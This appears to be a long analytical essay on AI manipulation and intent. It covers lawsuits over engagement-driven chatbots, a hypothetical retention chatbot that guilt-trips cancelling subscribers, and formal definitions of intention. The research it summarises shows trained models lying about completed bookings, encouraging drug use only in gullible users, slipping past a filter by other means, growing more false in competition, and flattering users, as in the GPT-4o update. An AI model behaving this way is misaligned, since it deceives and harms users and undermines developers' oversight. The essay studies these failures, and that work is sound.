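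Gervais and Nay apply this to engagement. If developers program a chatbot to maximise session time, and it does so by exploiting emotional vulnerabilities, the harm is in their view "the successful execution of the design goal". They also ran two experiments on AI agents. In one, the agents kept pursuing their objectives through a series of obstacles, and in the other, agents in a negotiation used deceptive tactics that nobody had specified. They use these results as evidence of what deployers can now be expected to know, rather than of any guilt on the agents' part. This makes it harder for a deployer to claim that such behaviour was a surprise.

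Ayres and Balkin start from the opposite assumption, that present AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. They describe AI programs as risky agents that act on behalf of people, and propose holding those people to objective standards such as reasonable care. In their example, a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. It makes no sense to ask whether the model acted with malice, and they think it should be compared to a badly designed product rather than a reckless journalist. The designers should have chosen the training material carefully, tested for the problem and kept updating the system.

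Their main argument is that the law often considers a human speaker's actual state of mind to protect the speaker's liberty, because people who fear punishment for an honest mistake may keep quiet. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. This is persuasive about the program but less so about its developers, who are people and may respond to the risk of punishment by making their chatbot duller than its users would like.

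The two articles are closer than their opening claims suggest. Both keep responsibility with humans. Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of the view that machines can't have intentions, so responsibility must always go back to a human. But Ayres and Balkin also want the law to *ascribe* intentions to AI programs where necessary, by presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does.

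Both proposals combine inferring intent with imputing it, which matters more for deciding whether manipulation took place. A court infers intent when it concludes from the evidence that somebody had it. It imputes intent when it treats somebody as having had it, whatever the evidence about their mind, because this serves some purpose of the law. An imputation can be unjustified or unwise, but it can't be mistaken in the way an inference can, because it is not a finding about what the person intended. If manipulation between people requires a real aim, only inference helps to find one. Imputing an intention to the travel designer might be good policy, but it wouldn't tell us whether she manipulated anyone. The remark about the design goal describes only what the score rewarded, so it also leaves open whether any developer chose, or knowingly accepted, the exploitation that raised the score.

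### Purpose inferred from engagement features

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her fourteen-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. Her complaint alleged that the company had designed the system to respond with empathy, keep conversations going and encourage long use, and had not protected vulnerable users. It did not allege that the chatbot meant him harm. The company answered that the chatbot was a neutral tool for users' creative expression. In 2025 a federal court let the case go ahead. As Gervais and Nay read the decision, the judge considered how the system behaved and whether the company should have foreseen emotional dependence, and did not treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive.

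A ruling at that stage decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. Nobody later established what the company had intended. The case settled in January 2026, according to Eve's *The Tort Report*, a legal newsletter. The Nation (2026) reports that Character.AI and its partner Google settled this suit and another without admitting liability.

Plaintiffs in a newer set of cases infer the developer's purpose more openly. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, mainly alleging that the company made unfounded claims about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also cite some models' sycophancy and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Florida had sued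 on similar grounds in June, so courts in nine states are due to consider many of the same claims. Private suits are also under way in San Francisco. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, families were still waiting in December to learn whether the company would be held legally responsible.

A sycophantic, emotional chatbot is weaker evidence of an intent to manipulate if firms without that intent are also likely to produce one. They might well do so, because training can produce both features without anyone asking for them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of firms that want to build dependency would have such a chatbot, and so would 70 per cent of firms that don't. Someone who began by thinking the two kinds of firm equally likely should then raise their estimate that a firm with such a chatbot wants to build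 dependency only from 50 to 56 per cent. Now suppose investigators find an experiment log showing that staff kept a clingy style of reply because it lengthened sessions, and that such a log would turn up at 50 per cent of firms that want to build dependency and 5 per cent of those that don't. From the same starting point, the log alone would raise the estimate to 91 per cent. The chatbot's features are therefore a good reason to look for documents, but a much weaker basis for inferring intent without them.

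A court can hold a company liable for the harm its platform causes without finding that anyone meant to manipulate users. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and operating their platforms, and concluded that design features had caused addiction and mental health harms. Negligence doesn't require an intent to addict people. However, half of the $6 million award was punitive, and California reserves punitive damages for malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can consist of consciously disregarding other people's safety, so the punitive damages suggest something like recklessness, which is still less than a plan to addict people.

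### The cancellation chatbot before and after the third month

From the beginning, the firm with the cancellation chatbot wanted subscribers to stay, as its choice of training score shows. It directly intended that result, but not any particular way of achieving it. A plain reply that reminded people of a useful feature would have served the firm's aim equally well. For the first two months nobody at the firm knew about the hurt reply, so nobody there intended it, directly or indirectly.

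The developers were probably negligent. Research on companion apps had already found emotional appeals when users said goodbye, and rewarding a chatbot for keeping people who want to leave is an obvious way to produce more of them. Checking would have taken little work. If one cancelling conversation in twenty contained the hurt reply, someone who read 100 of these conversations at random would have had a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, chance of missing it. The developers were reckless only if they realised that the score might produce something like this and went ahead without checking. The facts of the case don't show whether they realised it, but an email from the planning stage might.

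In the third month they read about the reply in a report and leave it in place. They still haven't written it, but saying that they merely failed to remove it is a poor defence, because they go on running the chatbot. A shopkeeper who discovers that his scale reads heavy and keeps using it has started to cheat his customers, even though he never touched the mechanism.

Their reason for leaving the reply in place also matters. If they keep it because it retains more subscribers, they have adopted the guilt trip as their means, and on Baron's account the firm is now manipulating people. It may still not be manipulation under a definition that requires them to want the subscriber to go wrong, since they would be just as happy if she stayed for a good reason. If they keep it because the engineer who could change it is on leave, they knowingly tolerate it, like Bentham's hunter. If they sincerely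 believe that customers enjoy a bit of warmth and see through it, they may only be mistaken. One test of these explanations is what the firm would do if the reply stopped retaining subscribers. If it would then remove the reply within a week, the engineer's absence was not the reason for keeping it.

The answer would be more complicated if one company had trained the chatbot and another had deployed it. The report in the third month might reach only the deployer. The deployer's intention would then make the influence manipulative, while the company that trained the chatbot would be at most negligent. Knowledge might also be divided within a company, if one employee knows about the wording, another knows that it keeps subscribers, and they never talk. A court could attribute their combined knowledge to the company, but neither employee has adopted the guilt trip as a means of keeping subscribers.

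A subscriber who tries to cancel in the second month and one who tries in the fourth may read the same words, feel the same guilt and stay for the same bad reason. If manipulation requires a person's intention, the firm manipulated only the second of them. Similarly, the shopkeeper overcharged his early customers before he began to cheat. The word "overcharged" covers all his customers, early and late, but there is no equally settled word for what happened to both subscribers, unless it is "manipulation".

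## Treating the training objective as the system's intention

What the developers knew about the hurt reply changed between the second month and the fourth, but the rule for scoring the chatbot did not. One could therefore look for the intention in the training objective, the quantity that training pushes a system to increase. On this view, the objective plays the role of a person's aim, so training the chatbot towards replies that make subscribers stay is the equivalent of the choirmaster wanting his alto to stay. Investigators wouldn't have to search the firm's emails or settle whether a program has a mind, because the developers wrote the objective into the training code. The verdict would also be the same for both subscribers.

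At least one definition of manipulation already works roughly like this. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, a 2021 definition by Kenton and colleagues leaves out intent, and one of its criteria is whether the human's response benefits the AI system, as judged by the system's objective. That objective is different from the incentives it creates. Training creates an incentive for any behaviour that would raise the system's score, whether or not the system ever learns that behaviour. The cancellation chatbot's objective covers only whether people stay subscribed, but if guilt keeps them subscribed, training also creates an incentive to cause guilt.

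### Incentives as paths in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) makes this idea precise with causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have nodes for the system's decision, facts about the world and the score. An arrow into a decision shows what the system can observe when it decides, and any other arrow shows that the first node influences the second. A system has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X if influencing X is a way to change its score. The diagram allows such an incentive exactly when its arrows lead from the decision through X to the score.

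A path shows only that an incentive is possible, and whether there is one depends on the numbers. A system that already makes the best decisions it can has an incentive to control X if giving X alone the value it would have had under some other decision would change the expected score.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply the method to a program that recommends news. In the simplest diagram, the article affects the user's record of clicks, and the clicks determine the score. But suppose Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a node for the user's tastes, which the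 program can't observe. What people read can also change their tastes, and this adds a path:

article shown now → user's tastes → clicks on later articles → score

The designers wanted the program to get clicks by suiting people's tastes, but it can also get them by changing those tastes into ones that are easier to suit. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They call tampering learnable if changing tastes would raise the program's expected score. A program exploits tampering only if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on tastes.

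They then trained a simple recommender on five simulated users. It made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The most left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a right-wing one. The researchers also built in a rule, based on studies of social media, that articles from the opposing side make partisan users more partisan. With left-wing users, the recommender learned to use roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to identify their leanings. In the next quarter it recommended mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and after that it recommended the left-wing articles they had become keener on.

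Showing the most left-wing user a right-wing article lowers expected clicks by 0.3. If it also raised her chance of clicking on each later left-wing article by 0.02 (an invented figure), the program would recover the loss after 15 of them. The tactic is therefore worthwhile early in a series of 30 and pointless near the end. The recommender exploited every user in this way except the centrist. Because the researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, they showed that a standard algorithm can find this tactic where the effect exists, but not how strong the effect is on real platforms.

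The diagram for the cancellation chatbot has at least two paths:

reply → subscriber's guilt → whether she stays → score

reply → what she knows about the service → whether she stays → score

The rise in average reward from 0.10 to 0.16 gives the chatbot an incentive to send the hurt reply, but it doesn't establish an incentive to cause guilt. To establish that, we have to imagine subscribers who receive the hurt reply but feel only as much guilt as the plain reply would have caused. If 110 in 1,000 of them would stay, guilt accounts for 50 of the 60 extra subscribers. If 160 would still stay, the hurt reply works in some other way, perhaps by puzzling people until they give up on cancelling.

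The path through what she knows would be legitimate. A reply reminding her of a feature she had forgotten might also raise the score, and the chatbot would then have an incentive to control her beliefs, even though it would be using rational persuasion. People who argue for a living have the same kind of incentive. So an incentive to influence what people think or feel isn't enough for manipulation, and the diagram doesn't show either path to be worse than the other.

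The same difficulty affects attempts to design the incentive away. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing them. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people's interests also change by themselves, and a user who takes up politics would keep getting recommendations based on her old interests. The cancellation chatbot has a more basic problem, because a reply can keep a subscriber only by influencing her, whereas some articles suit a reader better than others before she has read any of them. If the developers stopped rewarding the chatbot for influencing her at all, they would have nothing left to reward. They would have to reward replies that persuade her by informing her but not those that persuade her through guilt, which they can do only if they already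 know which influences are manipulative.

### Whether an objective can be a goal

Treating the objective as an intention also assumes that training can give a system a goal. Patrick Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that it can for some systems but not others. A heart's function is to pump blood, because natural selection favoured hearts that did so, but a heart doesn't pursue a goal. Training can give features of a program functions in much the same way, by preserving the settings that had good effects. To have a goal, Butlin argues, a system must also learn to produce outputs because they contribute to reward over a whole series of interactions, and its learning must be sensitive to how each output affects what it encounters next.

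A program that labels photographs fails this test. During training it receives the correct label for each picture, and its answer doesn't affect which picture comes next. A program that learns video games from the score passes, because it learns to make moves that earn no points immediately but lead to positions where it can score. Butlin says that language models trained only to predict text have no goals, for the same reason the photograph program fails. He also generally excludes programs for "bandit" problems, named after slot machines, where a program learns which of several options gives the highest reward but its choices never change the situation it faces.

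The cancellation chatbot is hard to classify. If each customer gets one reply and the next conversation starts afresh, its training looks like a bandit problem. The hurt reply would then have the function of keeping subscribers, but the chatbot would have no goal. Within a reply, however, each piece of text affects the next, and the reply is scored only at the end. Training may strengthen a wistful opening because of the plea that tends to follow it. Described this way, the chatbot seems to meet Butlin's condition. It would be strange if the answer depended on whether we count replies or pieces of text. This is less of a problem when developers score long conversations, in which a chatbot can be affectionate early on and ask for something in return later.

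A critic might say that even then the purpose belongs to the trainer. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees because the householder wants it warm, and the chatbot's score likewise reflects what the firm wants. Butlin discusses a related objection to an earlier theory of agency, in which Daniel Dennett asked why learning should matter more than design. Butlin suggests that part of the answer may be that an agent must have some independence from what its designers knew, though he admits there is more to be said.

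That answer works better for means than for ends. The firm chose to pursue retention without choosing guilt as the method. Similarly, a farmer may train a sheepdog to bring in the flock, and the dog may discover for itself that nipping helps. But the dog also wants praise or its supper, while the chatbot may want nothing, so the critic can still insist that the chatbot only found a method for somebody else's purpose. If the chatbot does have a goal in Butlin's sense, the goal is greater reward. It would intend that the subscriber stay, but not necessarily that she feel guilty or decide badly.

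### Training on what users like

Experiments can show how readily training turns an incentive into behaviour. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early demonstration for chatbots. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model to produce more of what earned a thumbs-up, collected new conversations and repeated the process. The conversations came from 28 scenarios with about 128,000 starting points, and covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

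The original model behaved well in nearly all the scenarios, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking scenarios, the tool failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the failure. The model learned to say that it had made the booking, or to make the user doubt that the trip was a good idea. In the conversations about personal problems, some simulated users wanted approval for taking drugs or stealing, and the model learned to encourage them.

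In one version, only 2 per cent of these users would reward encouragement, and the researchers' instructions described this group as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the others sensible advice. The objective rewards this targeting, since encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98 per cent. Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect, and the trained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

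Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by having another model remove objectionable conversations from the training data. In the booking scenarios this stopped the lies, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. This is probably the best evidence for treating an objective as something like an aim, because training produced a second method when the first was blocked, much as people look for another way to get a result they want. But this happened while training was still running, so it doesn't show whether the finished chatbot would adapt in the same way. It also doesn't show whether the reasoning the chatbot wrote out before replying reveals an intent, and the researchers are cautious about that.

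The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers wrote the simulated users' instructions and so decided what those users would reward. They call their version of the advice scenario unrealistic. They defend the experiment by arguing that a small minority of real users with such tastes would be enough. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on real users.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, were instructed to stay truthful while writing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a message, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. Another model then checked the messages for misrepresented products or disinformation. The table shows the results for this method, including how often each trained model won against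 its untrained version.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | False or misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 0.9% → 1.4% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 1.7% → 4.0% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 7.8% → 6.6% |

Falsehood increased in five of the six cases, so instructions to be truthful were not enough to prevent it. But this doesn't show that the falsehoods caused the models' success. Qwen misrepresented products about 50% more often but sold hardly any more, while Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. El and Zou find that success and harmful behaviour mostly rose together, but showing that the harmful behaviour produced the success would require comparing truthful and untruthful versions of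 the same message.

A score can also reward behaviour that no one would intend. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han and colleagues describe training a chatbot to get "love" reactions. A second model scored each reply by predicting from its text whether users would react that way. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.8 per cent in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Users often leave a "love" reaction at the end of a conversation, so the predictor had probably learned to associate farewells with love. The chatbot could therefore raise its score by saying goodbye, without making users like its replies any more. In a causal influence diagram, this path runs from the reply to the prediction and bypasses the user. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided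 Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour instead of a single reaction, which makes it easier to see what a rising score consists of.

### How strongly training favours a reply

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on human preferences makes a chatbot more sycophantic. They study a common form of training that maximises the average score of the chatbot's replies minus a penalty for departing from the original model. At its optimum, this training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(β*r*) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here *r* is the reply's score, and β measures how hard training pushes towards higher scores.

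Suppose imitation alone had left the cancellation chatbot sending the hurt reply in 1 of every 100 cancelling conversations, and the plain reply in the rest. The average scores of the two replies differ by 0.06, so training changes the odds of the hurt reply from 1/99 to

(1/99) × e^(0.06β).

Under the same objective, the hurt reply appears in about 17 per cent of conversations when β is 50 and about 80 per cent when β is 100. If the original model never produced the hurt reply, the trained model would never produce it either, whatever the value of β.

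Shapira and colleagues also tested how often reward models score flattery above correction. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, had a model write 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the best-scoring of many candidate replies under the same reward model made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the rest, so it would be misleading to say that the objective amounts to an aim to flatter.

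### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI met this problem in ChatGPT, which by the company's count had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

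OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Both are a company's early explanations of its own mistake, and neither reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, but they fit what Shapira and colleagues found.

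Nobody had asked for flattery, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged it. If the training objective is the system's intention, the updated model intended whatever the combined signals favoured, even though this contradicted its developers' guidelines. That is awkward for anyone who wants to infer the developers' purposes from the objective. It is less so for someone who thinks the system has an aim of its own, because that aim can differ from what its developers wanted.

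OpenAI's developers had some warning. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. The developers had more warning than the travel designer who never opened her winning page, but less than the cancellation chatbot's developers in the third month, who had read about the actual reply.

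### Where objectives and aims come apart

Combining several signals makes it hard to say what the objective is even when every signal is known. Suppose the firm behind the cancellation chatbot starts deducting *w* points whenever a customer complains, and that 3 per cent of customers complain after the plain reply and 9 per cent after the hurt one. The average scores are then 0.10 − 0.03*w* and 0.16 − 0.09*w*, which are equal when *w* is 1. Training favours the hurt reply when *w* is 0.9 and the plain one when *w* is 1.1. It seems more natural to say that the firm wants the same two things throughout and has changed the weight it gives one of them than to say that the system's intention changes somewhere in between. A person who weighs kindness against success also has mixed aims, but we can usually ask her what she was trying to do on a particular occasion, which we can't learn from a weighted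 sum.

The objective also specifies an outcome but not a means. A salesman on commission earns more by selling more, whether he explains the product well or frightens his customers, and we don't conclude from his contract that he intends to frighten anyone. This may not matter to someone who accepts Marcia Baron's condition for manipulation between people, an aim combined with recklessness about the means. The objective could supply the aim, but a score that counts only retention doesn't establish recklessness. A commission likewise counts only sales, and an honest salesman who works for one isn't reckless, because he takes care over how he sells. Whether a chatbot takes similar care over how it keeps people depends on what it has learned.

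An incentive may also fail to produce the behaviour it rewards. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives several reasons, including too little data, too little training and a system too simple to learn the behaviour. Suppose a second firm trains a chatbot with the same score on similar customers, but its chatbot happens never to produce a plea, and so never gets a point for one. Both chatbots have the same objective and incentive, but only the first makes people feel guilty. It would be unfair to call the second manipulative because of what its score would have rewarded.

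In the opposite case, a chatbot sends the plea although its score never rewarded doing so. For example, one that has had only the imitation stage of training may beg a customer to stay because people in its training text begged in similar situations. Strictly speaking, imitation does give it an incentive to write such pleas, since reproducing them improves its predictions. But that incentive doesn't depend on any reader's response, because the text it learns to predict already exists. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* concludes that one has to examine the whole training set-up, including the data, not only the objective. Anyone who treats the objective as the intention would have to say that this chatbot didn't intend to keep anyone, even if it sent the hurt reply word for word.

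The objective gives the same answer for both subscribers. If the chatbot was trying to keep the woman who cancelled in the fourth month, it was also trying to keep the one who cancelled in the second. But by the same reasoning, it was trying just as hard to keep everyone who received the plain reply, because their conversations were scored the same way.

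## Testing whether the trained system acts with intent

Once training ends, the score no longer affects the cancellation chatbot, but the chatbot keeps the ways of replying it learned. To find out what it is trying to do, if anything, investigators can change its circumstances and see whether its replies adapt. Similarly, if a man leaves his umbrella at home on dry days, we usually infer that he carries it for the rain and not for show. These tests are for functional intent and don't address whether the chatbot is conscious.

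According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), researchers still have no agreed formal definition of intention, and Shoham and Leyton-Brown call the attempt to find one "the road to hell" in their textbook.

### Planning, foresight and making a difference

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* counts a system as intending a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This test is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. Many systems learn by trying things more or less at random to find out how they score, and such a system might do something covert and harmful that happens to raise its score. A definition of manipulation that required covertness, harm and an incentive, but not intent, would include this case. The paper considers that definition too lax, because the system did it "accidentally" and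 doesn't do it consistently. A plea that the cancellation chatbot sends to most people who cancel is not an accident of this kind, though its first few pleas in training probably were.

Whether a system meets this definition depends a lot on the observer. It is natural to describe a chess program that searches through possible moves as planning, but a determined observer could describe a thermostat that way too. The paper acknowledges that nobody has settled what a system must do to count as planning.

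Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law. On this account an agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

- it could have acted differently
- it can observe or infer the result
- it foresees, by its own estimate, that its action can cause the result
- it aims at the result.

The result doesn't have to be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill, so it wouldn't matter that the hurt reply fails with 840 subscribers in 1,000. The fourth condition is the problem, because Ashton allows an agent to meet it without any explicit aim, as long as the agent could foresee that some other action was less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this by saying that courts do the same when someone points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires.

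But under this clause, almost any foreseen side effect counts as an aim. In one of Ashton's own examples, a man bombs a plane for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will die. Ashton classes their deaths as a side effect, which the bomber intends only indirectly. Yet the bomber could foresee that leaving the bomb at home was less likely to kill them, so by the fourth condition he aimed at their deaths.

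Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, avoid this by asking whether the agent would have acted the same way if the action had made no difference to the outcome. They assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, a measure of how good the results are for the agent. They first identify what the agent was trying to affect, then treat the best result the agent thought possible as the one it intended. For example, a surgeon who operates on a dying patient and loses him was trying to affect whether he lived, and she intended to cure him, not to cause his death.

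Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition treats the best possible result as the intended one, which causes a different problem. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a program that recommends videos. In the example, users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, and this gives the program its highest score, though nothing the program does can send anyone to sleep. The definition implies that the program intends users to "watch" by falling asleep, and doesn't intend the ordinary watching that its recommendations cause.

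### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward and colleagues keep the idea of making no difference but apply it to particular outcomes. On their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, leaving them alone would suit her just as well, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to collect the money but doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he is certain that he will.

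The full definition has two refinements. The first deals with people who act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but no single reason would be enough to make her give. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that passes the test together but would fail it if any outcome were removed. Each of Alice's reasons belongs to such a set, but receiving the charity's newsletter does not. Ward and colleagues also apply the test separately to different circumstances. A spy who signals a submarine into a minefield intends it to go there, but he does not intend that outcome when his signal fails and the submarine enters by chance.

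Their recommender example shows how the refinements work. Half the users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and the recommender can tell which. Users watch whatever matches their taste, and they always watch addictive videos. The recommender scores 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Suppose it shows addictive videos to everyone, which gives it an average score of 1. If it had always shown comedy instead, only the comedy lovers would have watched:

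0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

Now guarantee that the drama lovers would watch the comedies too:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.

With the guarantee, always showing comedy is just as good as showing addictive videos, so the recommender intends the drama lovers to watch. This comparison doesn't show that it intends the comedy lovers to watch, because they would have watched the comedies without any guarantee.

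Suppose instead that we compare showing the addictive videos with matching each user's taste. Matching already scores 1, so it is just as good without any guarantee. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the recommender intends anyone to watch.

### Which alternative to compare

The verdict therefore depends on which alternatives we consider. Ward and colleagues compare the agent's behaviour with a "reference set" of other policies it could have followed, and one suitable policy in the set is enough to establish intent. They don't give a rule for what belongs in the set. They say the recommender intends people to watch because any alternative would be just as good if people were certain to watch. That is true, but matching tastes was already just as good without that certainty, so their conclusion needs a worse alternative in the set, such as always showing comedy. If the set also contains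 always showing drama, the recommender intends the comedy lovers to watch as well.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the agent's action with the best alternative in the set, so adding taste-matching would instead remove the intention. They accept that the choice of comparison matters. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents. If taking the job is compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If it is compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way. They suggest comparing an action with doing nothing, with what people expected the agent to do, or with what morality required.

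This dependence is less arbitrary than it looks, because ordinary explanations work the same way. The number of viewers explains why the recommender shows addictive videos rather than comedy, but not why it shows them rather than videos that suit people's tastes, which would draw just as many viewers. When the accusation is manipulation, the most useful comparison is usually with an honest way of pursuing the same result. If the honest way would have worked equally well, the aim doesn't explain the dishonesty, and the recommender may just be using the first successful policy that training found.

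### Staying, guilt and unwarranted guilt

The cancellation chatbot could give a plain, honest reply instead of the hurt one, but the plain reply works less well. We assume for now that the chatbot's aims match its score, and that everyone who would stay after the plain reply would also stay after the hurt one. The hurt reply keeps 160 subscribers in 1,000. The table shows how many the plain reply would keep if we could guarantee that it had some other effect.

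| What we guarantee after the plain reply | Subscribers kept | Does the chatbot intend it when it sends the hurt reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | |
| The 60 extra subscribers stay | 160 | Yes |
| The subscriber feels guilty, and guilt explains all 60 | 160 | Yes |
| The subscriber feels guilty, and guilt explains 50 of the 60 | 150 | Yes, together with whatever keeps the other 10 |
| The subscriber feels guilty, and guilt explains none of the 60 | 100 | No |
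| Any guilt she feels is unwarranted | 100 | No |

The chatbot intends the 60 extra subscribers to stay. The other 100 are like the comedy lovers, because they would have stayed anyway.

Whether the chatbot intends to make people feel guilty depends on whether guilt is its means of keeping them or only a by-product. It also depends on what the chatbot represents, since Ward and colleagues' main definition uses the agent's own picture of the world. They borrow the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian. The pedestrian is his uncle, but Louis didn't know that and didn't intend to kill him in this way. Similarly, a chatbot that associates certain sentences with people staying, but has no representation of how those people feel, could intend them to stay without intending any guilt.

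By Ward and colleagues' definition, the chatbot doesn't intend the guilt to be unwarranted, because guilt keeps a subscriber whether or not she ought to feel it. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from the agent's decision to its utility, the same condition as for a control incentive, and whether the guilt is warranted isn't on any such path here. Under Ashton's definition, the chatbot counts as aiming at unwarranted guilt if it foresees that the plea will cause it and could have sent the plain reply. Ward and colleagues' definition seems closer to ordinary usage, since someone who would be just as pleased with deserved guilt isn't trying to cause the undeserved kind.

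### From the score to the finished system

These verdicts assumed that the chatbot's aims match its score, but a trained system's aims can differ from what its trainers rewarded. Ward and colleagues offer a version of their definition that uses only behaviour, so investigators can apply it without knowing the system's goals. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it behaves differently when that outcome is guaranteed. The two versions provably agree for a system that always does what is best for its goals, however its circumstances change, and that changes its behaviour only to gain something. Real systems meet these conditions approximately at best.

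In CoinRun, a simple video game, the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, so a program can score well just by running there. Researchers trained a program to collect the coin in this version, but when they put the coin in front of it, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Because guaranteeing the coin didn't change the program's behaviour, Ward and colleagues conclude that it hadn't intended to get the coin, at least not as a sufficient reason for running to the end. Another program, trained with coins in many different places, did change course, and they conclude that it intended to get them.

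The cancellation chatbot could resemble either program. Everyone who asked to cancel during training was someone who might leave, so a habit of pleading whenever someone writes "cancel" would have earned the same points as an aim of keeping them. Investigators could test which it is by having customers ask to cancel while explaining that their contract runs until December whatever anyone says. If the pleas stop, the chatbot was probably sending them to make people stay, but if they continue at the same rate, they look more like a habit.

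To test whether the chatbot uses guilt as a means, the customer could instead explain that appeals to her feelings only make her more determined to leave. If it does, it should then try something else, such as a discount. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* recommends a similar idea for measuring intent. The idea comes from Kenton and colleagues, who define agents roughly as systems that would adapt if their actions influenced the world differently.

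### Tests on language models

Ward and colleagues tried their behavioural test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In one conversation, a user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 tells him to take the aspirin if he isn't allergic. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him medical attention.

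In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, and stopped once the user had mentioned bananas. When the user mentioned apples instead, it kept hinting, which shows that it wasn't simply reacting to the mention of a fruit. They then told GPT-4 that the user would only say "banana" after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. It wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, did so, and then moved on to "banana".

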